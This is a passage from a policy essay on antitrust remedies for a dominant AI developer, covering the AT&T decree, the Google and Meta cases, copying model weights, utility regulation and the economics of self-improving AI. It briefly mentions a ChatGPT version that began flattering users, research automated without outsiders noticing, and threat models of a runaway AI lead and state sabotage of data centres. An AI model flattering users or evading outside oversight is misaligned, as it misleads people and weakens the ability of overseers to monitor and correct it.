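### Licensing the leader's inventions

The government had already sued AT&T in 1949, seeking to make it sell Western Electric, the subsidiary that made its equipment. The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to stay out of most businesses other than telecommunications. It also had to license its existing patents to other American companies without charge, and its future patents at reasonable royalties. Many of the patents came from Bell Labs, its research arm, which had invented the transistor in the previous decade.

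Martin Watzinger and three co-authors measured the effect in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020). The decree made 7,820 patents free to use, about 1.3% of all unexpired American patents. To measure follow-on invention, the researchers counted how often other companies' later patents cited the Bell patents, and compared this with citations to other owners' patents of the same age and technical field. Over the first five years, citations to the Bell patents rose by about 17% relative to the comparison group, and young and small companies accounted for much of the increase.

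But Watzinger and his co-authors found no increase within telecommunications, which they attribute to AT&T's continuing control of the market. AT&T's telephone companies bought their equipment from Western Electric, so an outsider with a free licence and a better switchboard had few customers to sell it to. Citations are an imperfect measure, because companies may cite a patent more readily when they no longer have to pay for it, but that would not explain why citations rose only outside telecommunications.

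The compulsory licensing of AT&T's patents in 1956 gave the most help to companies that entered markets AT&T did not control. An AI leader active in every market where its model is useful would leave fewer such markets for others to enter. Patent licences would also give other companies less than they did in 1956 if the leader kept its most important methods as trade secrets.

### Helping rivals to catch up

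In the search case, Mehta ordered Google to help its competitors. The Department of Justice and 11 states had sued on 20 October 2020, and he ruled in August 2024 that Google had broken the law. Google's share of American searches had grown from 80% in 2009 to 89.2% in 2020, and about half of all searches went through defaults covered by its contracts. In September 2025 he banned exclusive contracts for Google's search engine, browser and AI assistants, and barred Google from making its payments conditional on a default lasting more than a year.

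Mehta rejected Google's argument that a ban on exclusive contracts was enough, because freeing customers to choose would not give them a good alternative. More users had given Google more data, which had improved its results and attracted still more users. He therefore required Google to give qualified competitors some of its search index and some data on how people use its results. It must also supply them with search results and advertisements while they develop their own technology. These duties last six years.

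Judge Mehta refused to ban Google's payments for being the default search engine. In 2021 Google paid its partners more than $26 billion, and Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022. The government's economist thought a ban could move up to 31% of searches to competitors, but Mehta found this estimate too speculative. Eddy Cue, a senior Apple executive, testified that Apple had to choose what was best for its customers, "and today, that is still Google". If a court banned the payments, Apple would probably keep Google as the default and receive nothing, while Google would save billions that it could spend on improving its search engine. Partners that did switch would earn less, because no other search company could pay as much. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, feared that it might go out of business. A ban might have started a contest for Apple's business if there had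 been a second good search engine.

The case also changed because possible new rivals appeared. No witness at the first trial described generative AI (systems such as chatbots that produce text, images or code) as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing put it at the centre. Mehta therefore extended the orders to Google's own AI assistants and let AI companies qualify for the data. But the prospect of new competition also made him more cautious. Tech Policy Press' *Decision in US vs. Google Gets it Wrong on Generative AI* quotes his view that AI companies were better placed to challenge Google than any traditional search company had been for decades. It objects that none has anywhere near as many customers as Google, and that he overlooked Google's cloud computing business.

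Mehta's own findings support part of that objection. Microsoft had added AI to its Bing search engine, yet no new partner had made Bing its default and he knew of no resulting gain in its market share. Neeva, a search company built on AI, had already left the market. But Cloudwards' *Google Avoids Harshest Measures In Landmark Antitrust Case* quotes him as "prepared to revisit a payment ban" if his other remedies do not substantially restore competition.

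Both sides have appealed. Google argues that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The states want the court to ban Google from paying to be the default search engine. *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* (Dreid, 2026) quotes their complaint that Google is still "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct".

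In the FTC's case against Meta, competition from TikTok and YouTube prevented any remedy. The FTC had to show that Meta still had a monopoly at the time of judgment, almost five years after the suit began, so competition that grew during the lawsuit counted against the FTC. Meta is defending this approach on appeal, arguing that "in the here and now" it has no monopoly (Koenig, 2026, *Meta Tells DC Circ. To Reject FTC Appeal*). The D.C. Circuit will hear arguments in the Google and Meta appeals in January 2027 (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*).

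A company without even a potential rival could not use the arguments about competition that helped Google and Meta in court. A judge would have stronger grounds for a severe order, but if the order required the company to share its data, there would be no obvious recipient.

### The elephant and the voters

Crane expects AI eventually to make all these remedies ineffective. Two of his four assumptions concern the reasons for wanting competition. Producers learn from prices what people want, and the economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could collect that information. Crane thinks AI systems will predict demand without prices, and will even shape it. Competition also gives managers a reason to serve customers, which is useful because the law cannot easily discern or control their motives. Crane thinks an AI system's goals will be easier to discern because someone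 has to program them, although its reasoning may be impossible to follow. If he is right, the state could pursue the benefits of competition by regulating those goals.

His other two assumptions concern whether competition is possible. Companies in older industries stopped gaining efficiency, or even lost it, once they passed a certain size. Crane doubts that AI companies will reach that point soon, because more users bring more data, which improves the system and attracts more users. He also expects AI systems to carry skills from one industry to another. A system that writes insurance might learn to prevent fires, then to build houses, and then cars and aeroplanes.

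Competitors could also disappear without any conduct that a court would condemn. Crane imagines a beach ice-cream machine whose AI sets prices to maximise profit, but never below the cost of making one more ice cream. It learns to cut its prices sharply whenever another seller arrives, and other sellers stop coming. Because the price never falls below that cost, this is not predatory pricing in the usual legal sense. An AI company whose costs are nearly all fixed could likewise charge very little without going below the cost of serving one more customer.

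Crane raises a practical and a political objection to breaking up such a company. A court can forbid companies to merge or fix prices, but he compares an order against dominance that comes from a vastly better product to "telling an elephant to stop growing". Politically, he thinks voters would refuse to split an AI company if it meant giving up life-saving medicines and much lower prices. Judge Hand wrote in *Alcoa* that Congress wanted to preserve industry in small units "in spite of possible cost", but Crane argues that voters want this less as they have to give up more for it. Splitting Standard Oil and AT&T required little sacrifice because their smaller successors were about as efficient, or close enough for voters to accept the difference.

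The political objection assumes that voters' wish for small units stays the same as dividing a large company means giving up more benefits. But a company powerful enough to produce all those benefits might also frighten people, and they might then give up more of them to divide it. Crane himself expects the change to take time. Electricity took about forty years to spread through the economy, and he thinks competition law will survive for a generation or more, with merger control lasting longest.

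Crane also considers making parts of a monopoly compete with one another, and finds that this could raise prices. Suppose customers would take 100 units if the product were free and one fewer for each euro added to the price, and production costs nothing. A single monopolist charges €50, sells 50 units and earns €2,500. If a court splits it into a manufacturer and a retailer, each setting prices for its own profit, the manufacturer charges €50 and the retailer adds another €25. They sell 25 units at €75 and earn €1,875 between them, so both the customers and the company lose. Divisions selling the same product would avoid this, but Crane expects their AI systems to learn not to undercut each other. The owner would also keep all the power.

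### Copying the model

An AI model is easy to copy. Most of what a company gains by training a model is in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which are stored as computer files. A court could order the leader to give these files to another company, which would then very quickly have an equally good model. The leader would keep its own copy. The breakup of Standard Oil, by contrast, gave each new company only part of the business.

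This weakens Crane's practical objection, because the order would not have to stop the leader from growing. Voters would also lose less, because the existing model could still discover the same medicines. The drawbacks would come later, when two companies each paid to train a successor or each had too few chips to train a very good one.

A court would still need to find a violation, and a reason to think that handing over the model was a suitable remedy for it. A legislature could instead create a no-fault power to order the transfer. In either case, a rival that matched the leader on the day of the transfer might not match it a year later.

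If AI systems did most AI research and the leader kept four times as many chips as the company receiving a copy of its model, the leader could run four times as many AI research agents, each as good as its rival's. If progress were proportional to the number of agents and the leader doubled its capability every four months, the recipient would need sixteen months to double its own. After one year the leader would have multiplied its capability by 8 and the recipient by about 1.7, so the leader would be almost five times as capable. Four times as many agents may not produce results four times as fast, in which case the gap would grow more slowly. But a court or regulator that ordered the model copied and left the chips where they were would probably have to repeat the order.

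Besides chips, the recipient would need the virtual environments in which a model tries difficult problems and learns from correct answers. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that progress now depends heavily on these environments. Like the weights, they are files and easy to copy, but engineers build them separately, so the order would have to name them, along with the training software and any other tools the model relies on. Chrome's dependence on Google shows how long such a list can become.

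Staff are harder to share because a court can stop the leader from punishing engineers who leave, but cannot make them work for the recipient. If the best engineers stayed, the leader would keep much of the knowledge that was never written down. An order covering weights, environments, chips and staff would amount to breaking up the laboratory, and the court would still have to decide whether the leader must share each later model. A permanent duty to hand over new models would avoid repeated lawsuits, but the recipient could then rely on the leader's research and stop doing its own.

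Each copy also gives thieves another target, and a court cannot recall a stolen model once someone has published it. Suppose, for illustration, that each company holding the weights has a 5% chance each year of having them stolen. With five holders, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 23%, if the thefts are independent. The risk would be higher if the new holders had weaker security than the original, which they may.

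Google's case raised a milder version of this problem. In a second opinion, also titled *United States v. Google LLC* (2025), Mehta decided in December who may receive the search data. A qualified competitor must meet data-security standards, accept regular audits, pose no risk to national security and show that it plans to compete. Google wanted competitors to show every year that they still met these conditions, while the plaintiffs preferred to investigate when something looked wrong. Mehta sided with Google because an audit might reveal misuse only after the damage was done. That reasoning is stronger for a model that could help someone attack computers or make weapons.

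Rivals can also use a model without receiving a copy. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) describes application programming interfaces, which let developers' software send requests to a model that stays with its owner. If a court or regulator ordered the leader to open such an interface to rivals, the weights would stay in one place. But the rivals would then depend on the leader's computers, and a regulator would have to watch for the leader slowing their service or studying what they were building.

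### Regulating price and service

Governments have often accepted that a railway, water company or electricity network would remain a monopoly, and regulated it as a public utility. This can work without a rival, but the regulator must be able to determine what the service costs and recognise when its quality falls.

The usual method allows the company to recover its costs and earn a reasonable profit on the capital it has invested. If a utility has €4 billion in annual running costs, €2 billion in annual depreciation and €20 billion of capital on which the regulator allows an 8% return, it may collect €7.6 billion a year (€4 billion + €2 billion + €1.6 billion). The regulator then sets prices that should bring in that amount.

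Crane thinks this would work badly for a giant AI company. Such a company might sell thousands of products that all rely on the same expensive research, with no obvious rule for how much of that research each customer should pay for. He sees more use in another part of utility law, the duty to serve everyone without discrimination. But that duty would not stop the company from charging too much or neglecting quality.

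The method could also increase the company's lead. In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed that a utility will invest too much if its allowed return is higher than what it pays for capital. If the company in the example could borrow at 6%, every extra €1 billion of data centres would earn it €80 million a year and cost €60 million in interest. Customers would pay for computing capacity that the company might then use for its own research. A regulator could refuse to count unnecessary data centres, but it would need to know which ones were unnecessary.

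Narechania and Sitaraman argue for using utility rules anyway, with price regulation as only one of several tools. They divide the AI industry into layers, from chips and cloud computing to models and the applications that people use. The lower layers are highly concentrated, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate cloud computing. A company that controls one layer can favour its own products in the next. Narechania and Sitaraman therefore propose equal access, rules that let different companies' products work together, and structural separation, which could bar a company that rents out computing power from also selling AI models. They argue that regulators can keep up with AI because the basic structure of the industry has been fairly stable, even though models improve quickly. They also warn that waiting gives the largest companies time to gain political influence.

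They also support public options, which are services the government provides alongside private ones, such as public libraries. A public AI model could restrain prices even if it were somewhat worse than the leader's, because people who needed help with letters and tax forms could use it instead. But it would do little to limit a leader whose advantage lay in research that the public model could not do. To build a model equal to the leader's, a government would need scarce chips and engineers.

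Goldstein and Salib reply that these rules could damage innovation. They don't think AI is a natural monopoly, but even if some companies gained market power, they think the government should do "nothing, at least for now". They rely on the work of Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, 2025 Nobel laureates in economics, in which the prospect of temporary monopoly profits encourages companies to invent, much as a patent does. A price limit saves customers money today but reduces the reward for the next invention. Goldstein and Salib therefore consider price and quality rules especially harmful, and argue that they could eventually lead to higher prices and worse products.

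Their argument is strongest for the industry they describe, which has several laboratories at the front and cheaper competitors about six months behind. High profits encourage these companies because each has some chance of winning them. If one company moved permanently out of reach, its profits would no longer encourage the others. Aghion, Howitt and three colleagues made a related point in *Competition and Innovation* (2005). In their model, companies at the same technological level invent to escape competition, while a leader already as far ahead as the model allows has no reason to invent. A self-improving AI company might continue its research for other reasons, but Goldstein and Salib's case for leaving "a bit of" market power alone does not extend to a monopoly that nobody can challenge.

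An equal-access rule could let every customer buy the same model on the same terms without limiting what the developer charges for its invention. The rule would not cover a model that the developer sells to nobody, unless lawmakers also limited how long a company could keep a model for its own use. That limit would conflict with safety whenever the developer was withholding the model because it was dangerous.

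### Fifty-eight months

Even a well-designed remedy can arrive too late. The search case took about 58 months from the complaint in October 2020 to the remedies opinion in September 2025. If an AI company's capability had doubled every four months during that time, it would have doubled about 14.6 times and grown roughly 25,000-fold. This example illustrates how slow litigation is, but the doubling rate is an assumption rather than a measurement of any company, and nobody could check the figure without first defining "capability".

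If every competitor improved equally fast, such growth would leave the ratio between them unchanged. But if the leader doubled every four months and its nearest competitor every six, the leader would be about 29 times ahead by the time of the remedy, even if the two were equal when the complaint was filed. An order based on the facts in the complaint would then no longer fit the market.

The 58 months also leave out the time needed to carry out the order. The final judgment came in December 2025. By late October 2026, 72 months after the complaint (18 doublings in the illustration), Google was still not ready to provide all the required data and search results, and the appeals court had not yet heard the case. Koenig (2026) reports in *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* that Mehta was worried the preparations were dragging on.

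Courts and regulators can act before a final decision by issuing interim orders. To get one under the Sherman Act, the US government normally has to show that it is likely to win and that waiting would cause serious harm. The European Commission can order interim measures when it finds a probable violation and a risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition. In 2019 it ordered Broadcom, which made chips for television boxes and modems, to stop applying certain exclusivity terms while the investigation continued. The order came less than four months after the Commission opened formal proceedings. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority used a similar power to make Meta suspend terms that shut rival AI chatbots out of WhatsApp.

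Both orders stopped a company from shutting out rivals while officials examined the case. An interim order could also prevent an AI leader from signing exclusive chip contracts, or make it keep supplying a rival with computing power. It could require the company to preserve its records and old models as evidence. It is poorly suited to breaking up the company or making it give away its model weights, because nobody could reverse those steps if the company later won. An interim order also requires a probable offence, so a leader that had simply invented something better would be unlikely to face one.

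Rules set in advance can take effect without a trial. Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, a company that reaches the thresholds has two months to notify the Commission, which then has 45 working days to name it a gatekeeper. The company must comply within another six months. The process takes roughly ten months, or two and a half doublings instead of 14.6. But the Act took years to write, and its usual thresholds require three years of figures. The Commission can also investigate a company whose position is not yet entrenched, though that takes longer.

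Rules written in advance have to define what they cover, which is hard when AI products change quickly. Mehta faced this difficulty when he defined the AI products his judgment covers. The plaintiffs proposed any product that uses generative AI, which would have included photo editing and email. Google proposed a narrower list that might have missed its future products. He settled on products whose main functions include answering questions on a wide variety of topics from publicly available information. That definition suits a dispute about search, but it would miss a system that a laboratory uses only to design the next one. A rule for such a system would need a different trigger that someone outside the company could check, such as the amount of computing used or the results of a test.

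## Would self-improving AI let a leader keep pulling away?

How much a slow remedy matters depends on whether an AI leader would keep its lead in the meantime. The leader would pull further ahead if AI systems kept speeding up AI research and rivals could not copy the results. By September 2026, AI systems were doing a growing share of the research at the leading companies. But published data did not show that progress had become self-accelerating, and the top place among publicly available models had been changing hands about every seven weeks.

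### From months to multiples

Suppose a rival follows the same path as the leader, three months later. If capability doubles every d months and the rival is L months behind, the leader has completed L/d more doublings, so it is 2^(L/d) times as capable. With a doubling time of four months, a three-month lag makes the leader 2^(3/4), or about 1.7, times as capable. Over a year, the rival would go from 1 to 8 and the leader from 1.7 to 13.5. The difference between them would grow, but the ratio would stay the same as long as the doubling time did.

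If the leader stays three months ahead, the ratio of its capability to its nearest rival's grows only when progress speeds up. If the doubling time for capability fell to one month, that lead would make the leader eight times as capable as the rival.

A more extreme possibility is that capability grows towards a limit date, when the formula gives an infinite value. In the simplest version, capability is proportional to 1 divided by the time left until the limit date. If the leader has s months left, a rival L months behind has s + L months left, so the leader is (s + L)/s times as capable.

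| Leader's progress | Capability ratio with a three-month lag |
|---|---|
| Doubles every 4 months | 1.7 |
| Doubles every month | 8 |
| Limit date 12 months away | 1.25 |
| Limit date 3 months away | 2 |
| Limit date 0.3 months away | 11 |

Steady doubling requires the rate of improvement to rise as fast as capability does. This is hard because the easiest improvements usually come first. AI companies have kept up the pace partly by adding people and chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the leading laboratories' staff grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the number of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year.

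In the simplest version of growth towards a limit date, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. With a year left, the next three doublings take six months, three months and six weeks. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that such growth is impossible unless the time between one AI system and the better one it helps to build shrinks towards zero. Training runs alone can now take three months or more. If no generation could take less than three months, a rival three months behind would be one generation behind, and the ratio would grow only if each generation made a bigger jump than the last.

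Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects infinite capability. Something would stop the process before the limit date, but the formula might fit well until then. He also describes growth that keeps accelerating without any limit date. For example, if the doubling time started at four months and halved every year, the ratio between a leader and a rival three months behind would rise from about 1.6 to nearly 7 in two years.

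A ceiling on capability would have the opposite effect. The rival would reach the ceiling three months after the leader, and the ratio would return to 1. After that, the lead would matter only for what the leader had done during those three months.

These ratios also depend on the scale used to measure capability. Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research institute Epoch AI calculates from many tests, and define capability so that each extra point multiplies it by about 2.7. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, scores one point more than its predecessor, but few users would call it 2.7 times as capable. A lag measured in months does not depend on the scale.

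### Research that speeds up research

Self-improvement does not guarantee acceleration, because the remaining discoveries may get harder faster than the AI researchers get better. Economists usually start from Charles Jones's 1995 formula, in which a technology improves at a rate proportional to N^λ × A^(1−β). N is the number of researchers, and A is the level of the technology, here the efficiency of AI software. λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work, and β is above zero because ideas get harder to find.

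With a fixed number of human researchers, the percentage growth rate falls over time. But if AI systems do all the research, doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many of them, so N rises in proportion to A. The percentage growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises if λ is greater than β, that is, if the return to research, r = λ/β, is above 1. Roughly, r is the number of times software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of research effort. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined the condition that r is above 1 in their 2025 report *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*

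If λ is 1, each doubling takes about 11% less time than the one before when r is 1.2, and about 19% more when r is 0.8. If the first doubling takes four months and r is 1.2, the doubling time would fall to one month after about 27 months. Over that period, the leader's advantage over a rival three months behind would grow from a factor of 1.6 to about 5.5. With an r of 1.9, the doubling time would fall to one month in under 11 months.

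Those two values are the ends of the range that Chan, Winter and colleagues report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), based on earlier work on three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed at such levels and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. They acknowledge that the estimates are very uncertain. Their co-authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, which hope to automate AI research.

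In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden examined how far the acceleration could go. They expected r to fall as software approached its limits. They estimated that full automation would probably produce more than three years of progress in less than one year, but was unlikely to produce more than ten.

### Not enough chips

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so a million AI researchers would soon have little to do if they could run only a few experiments between them. Better thinking might reduce the computing power they need, for instance by picking the most promising experiments or running them on small models. If it can't, the number of chips limits the speed of research, however good the AI becomes.

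In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power. This elasticity describes how much a company changes its mix of the two when their relative price changes. If it is above 1, extra labour can keep research accelerating on a fixed number of chips. If it is below 1, the number of chips caps research effort, and research can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

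Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers depending on whether they measured raw computing power or the number of large experiments it could run. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee, which gives an elasticity of 2.58. But the companies' largest models were also growing, so an experiment close to the size of the largest model became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted how many such experiments a company could run, the elasticity was −0.10, which is statistically no different from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless they get extra experiments.

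The data are too weak to choose between the two. Whitfill and Wu had 27 yearly observations, their headcounts mixed researchers with other staff, and they had no direct figures for research computing. They assumed research computing was always a third of training computing, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI spent about 90% of its research and development computing that year on experiments and 10% on final training runs, which would make research computing nine times training computing. The assumption could distort both results if the true ratio changed over the years, though a constant error would do no harm.

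Newer work has not settled the question. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. They add that nobody knows whether experiments must grow this way, since researchers can already predict some results from very small ones. The gains from better software may also depend on larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that training efficiency improves about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves both limits out of its model and considers only whether AI labour can replace human labour.

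A shortage of chips would stop a leader from pulling away through software alone, but it would not necessarily help rivals, because the lead would then go to whoever had the most chips. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, and Cunningham and colleagues treat this as another feedback loop. This loop is slower because factories and data centres take years to build. Competitors and regulators can also see them being built.

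### How strong the loop is now

Anthropic has published some of the most direct evidence about a single company. Chan and colleagues report that AI did 1% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. It also reported finding no sustained doubling in its speed of progress.

These findings are compatible. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, a project would take 74% as long as before, so research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to do half the work to double the speed. If it did 90%, research would go 10 times as fast, and at 99% it would go 100 times as fast.

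This arithmetic assumes that the tasks are done one after another and that AI takes no time, so the real gains would be smaller. It still suggests that a leader could pull away late and suddenly. A company that had automated 99% of its research would be ten times as fast as one that had automated 90%, although the two would have looked similar a little earlier.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated how close the industry is to acceleration that would continue without extra staff or chips. They multiply three numbers, and the product has to exceed 1. They use 1 for the return to research, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They use 6.5 for the response of capability to software efficiency, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch index. The third number, how much research effort rises with each extra point on the index, would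 have to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each additional point has raised productivity by about 9% on average since early 2025. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was still unclear whether AI helped engineers. Anthropic's staff have since put their own productivity gain at about fourfold, which is 9% a point, compounded over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think that fourfold is very likely an overestimate. They also think that the gain from each point is rising, so the current gain per point may be higher than the average.

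Their result could easily be reversed. One estimate in their survey of the evidence puts software efficiency growth at tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research inputs still only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% they estimate. Anthropic did not find a sustained doubling of its speed, which is some reason to think the threshold is still ahead, but this evidence comes from one company.

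The acceleration might also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to improve fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. A leader could then be far ahead in designing algorithms but only a little ahead in running a business or an army.

### Is AI a natural monopoly?

A leader might also pull away for ordinary commercial reasons. Tejas Narechania argued in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022) that training a model is expensive while answering one more question is cheap, so the average cost keeps falling as a company gains users. Users also supply data, which could help a leading model as it helped Google's search engine. Vipra and Korinek, in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (2023), likewise found that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly. They pointed to scarce chips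 and engineers and the advantage of being first. They expected intense competition among less capable models, much of it from models that anyone may download.

Goldstein and Salib reply that a fixed cost creates a natural monopoly only if it is large compared with the market. They cite speculation that GPT-5 cost about $1 billion to train and compare it with OpenAI's expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. A market of that size could pay for several such models. They also point out that OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google, even though in 2017 Google had plenty of money and huge data centres, and had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

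Goldstein and Salib also argue that followers can catch up cheaply. OpenAI spent over $100 million on training GPT-4, the best language model of 2023. In late 2024 DeepSeek reported training a better one for a little over $5 million, though Goldstein and Salib accept that this figure leaves out the research behind it. They cite an estimate that training costs halve every eight months. At that rate a model would still cost 59% of the original price after six months, so falling costs alone would not make it cheap to catch up. Their stronger reason is that capability rises slowly with the amount of computing used in training, so a developer that accepts a slightly worse model can save most of the cost.

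Goldstein and Salib think user data matters much less than it did when Narechania wrote, because models now learn by solving problems in virtual environments. Too much training on what users like can even make a model worse. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI had to explain why a version of ChatGPT had started flattering people.

Both sides describe a few companies with expensive models at the front and lively competition behind them, but they disagree about how much the front matters. Someone who wants help with a letter can use a model that is six months old. But Goldstein and Salib write about models that companies sell, and do not consider a leader whose best model speeds up its own research. A six-month lag puts followers behind by a factor of 2.8 if the doubling time is four months, and by a factor of 64 if it is one month. In the second case, they would be far behind even if they could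 match the leader's older models very cheaply.

### Rankings and hidden models

Public rankings so far fit Goldstein and Salib's description. Epoch AI found that the leader changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. It also found that open models, whose weights anyone can download, are about four months behind the best models.

But the lead can change even when no company is gaining on the others. If two equally able companies each release a better model every four months, and their releases are two months apart, the lead will change every two months. The count of 17 also doesn't measure the size of each lead, and some of the differences may be too small to matter. The four-month lag of open models was measured on tests, and a model may do better on a test than in months of practical work.

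Rankings also leave out companies' unreleased models. Suppose two companies release equally good models on the same day, but one finished its model six months ago and the other two months ago. If both have kept working at the same pace, the first is about four months ahead. That lead makes its best internal model twice as capable as its rival's if capability doubles every four months, and 16 times as capable if it doubles every month.

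*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models rival AI firms with a delay before one can respond to the other. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead, which makes it more tempting to break an agreement on pace. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is holding a model back to test its safety or to use it for research. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could automate much of their research without outsiders noticing, and that current reporting rules do not adequately cover this use.

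The company ranked second may have a better unreleased model than the company ranked first.

### How followers catch up

A follower can save time by using the leader's work. One cheap method is to train a model on a better model's answers. Vipra and Korinek cite Alpaca, which Stanford researchers made in March 2023 for less than $600. They trained a small open model from Meta on 52,000 examples that they had generated with an OpenAI model. A leader can make this harder by blocking suspicious accounts, or prevent it by not offering the model to anyone.

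Engineers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and California, where both companies are based, does not enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. Goldstein and Salib mention rumours that Meta offered $100 million pay packages to engineers at the two companies. But if AI systems did most of the research, the staff might know less about how the newest model worked, and a rival would gain less by hiring them.

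Publication used to spread knowledge quickly. Google published the transformer design, and its competitors built their businesses on it. A company that expects research to give it a lasting lead has less reason to publish. Someone could still steal a secretive leader's model, but they would also need enough chips to run it.

All this shortens the lag, but even a rival that needed only three months to copy each new model would be far behind if capability doubled every month.

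Some people argue that even a small lead would become permanent. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes their reasoning that once AI systems do all the research, progress depends only on who has the best systems, so any gap must keep growing, and ever faster. That follows if the return to research is above 1, chips do not limit progress and rivals cannot copy. If the return is below 1, the leader slows down sooner than its rival and the ratio between their capabilities shrinks. A rival that stole the leader's AI systems could also close most of the gap overnight.

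### Four years with the only bomb

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, a technology that looked decisive, from its first test in July 1945 until the Soviet Union's in August 1949. Theft shortened the American lead. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence the design of the plutonium bomb, which the first Soviet bomb closely copied. The American government had also published a general account of its project in August 1945, which showed other countries that several of the methods worked. In 1948 the Central Intelligence Agency thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was the middle of 1953, almost four years later than the actual test.

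The American nuclear monopoly did not make the Soviet Union obedient. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 with Soviet support, and four months later Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin. The United States had only about 9 bombs in 1946 and about 50 in 1948, and the Soviet army might have overrun western Europe in response to an attack. Some people, including the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, wanted the United States to threaten the Soviet Union with war while it still had no bomb, but President Truman did not do so.

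An AI lead could be more useful to its owner than the American lead in nuclear weapons was. Having a nuclear bomb did not help physicists design the next one faster, but an AI system could help design its successor. Each bomb also needed plutonium or enriched uranium, which took a long time to make, whereas a developer can copy an AI system onto every suitable chip it owns. However, AI is easier to steal. The Soviet Union had the bomb's design in 1945 and still needed four years to build the reactors and factories. A government that already had the chips could use a model's stolen weights within days.

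### Stopping the leader by force

A state that expected an AI leader to get permanently out of reach might try to stop it instead of catching up. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed that states deter one another by threatening to do this. It called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain sole control of AI far beyond human ability, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start by secretly corrupting a training run, go on to open cyberattacks on power supplies, and finally bomb the data centres. A state that expected this would not make the attempt. Hendrycks and his co-authors thought AI projects were so vulnerable to sabotage that states already deterred one another in roughly this way.

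A leader can face the threat of attack even without a comparable rival. A country that is years behind in AI may still have spies, hackers and missiles, and a data centre is a large, fragile building. But this threat constrains governments more than companies competing in the same country, because a company that attacked a competitor's data centre would be committing a serious crime, and its own government could punish it.

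Rivals would also have to notice the danger in time. Satellites can photograph a reactor or a missile site, but a self-improving AI might run in the same data centre as an earlier chatbot. If capability grows in inverse proportion to the time left before a limit date, a leader with six months left is only 1.5 times as capable as a rival three months behind, but with two weeks left it is about seven times as capable. A rival that waited for clear evidence might have only weeks to act, and one that acted earlier might attack a project that would never have produced a runaway lead. Chan and colleagues warn that the mere prospect of a decisive lead could push rivals towards pre-emptive action.

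The leader could prepare too, by spreading its chips over many sites and keeping copies of the weights, so that an attack would delay the project by weeks or months rather than end it. It could use its best model to find and repair weaknesses in its own networks before anyone else found them. It might also have nuclear weapons, in which case bombing its territory would risk retaliation.

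## May rivals agree to hold one another back?

AI developers could agree to slow down together so that none of them gets far ahead, but competition law makes this difficult. Competitors who make such an agreement may be committing a crime, even though the law allows a single company to get far ahead by making a better product.

### The rule against agreements

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Unlike Section 2, it applies to firms without monopoly power, but only when they act together. Executives can go to prison for up to ten years, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

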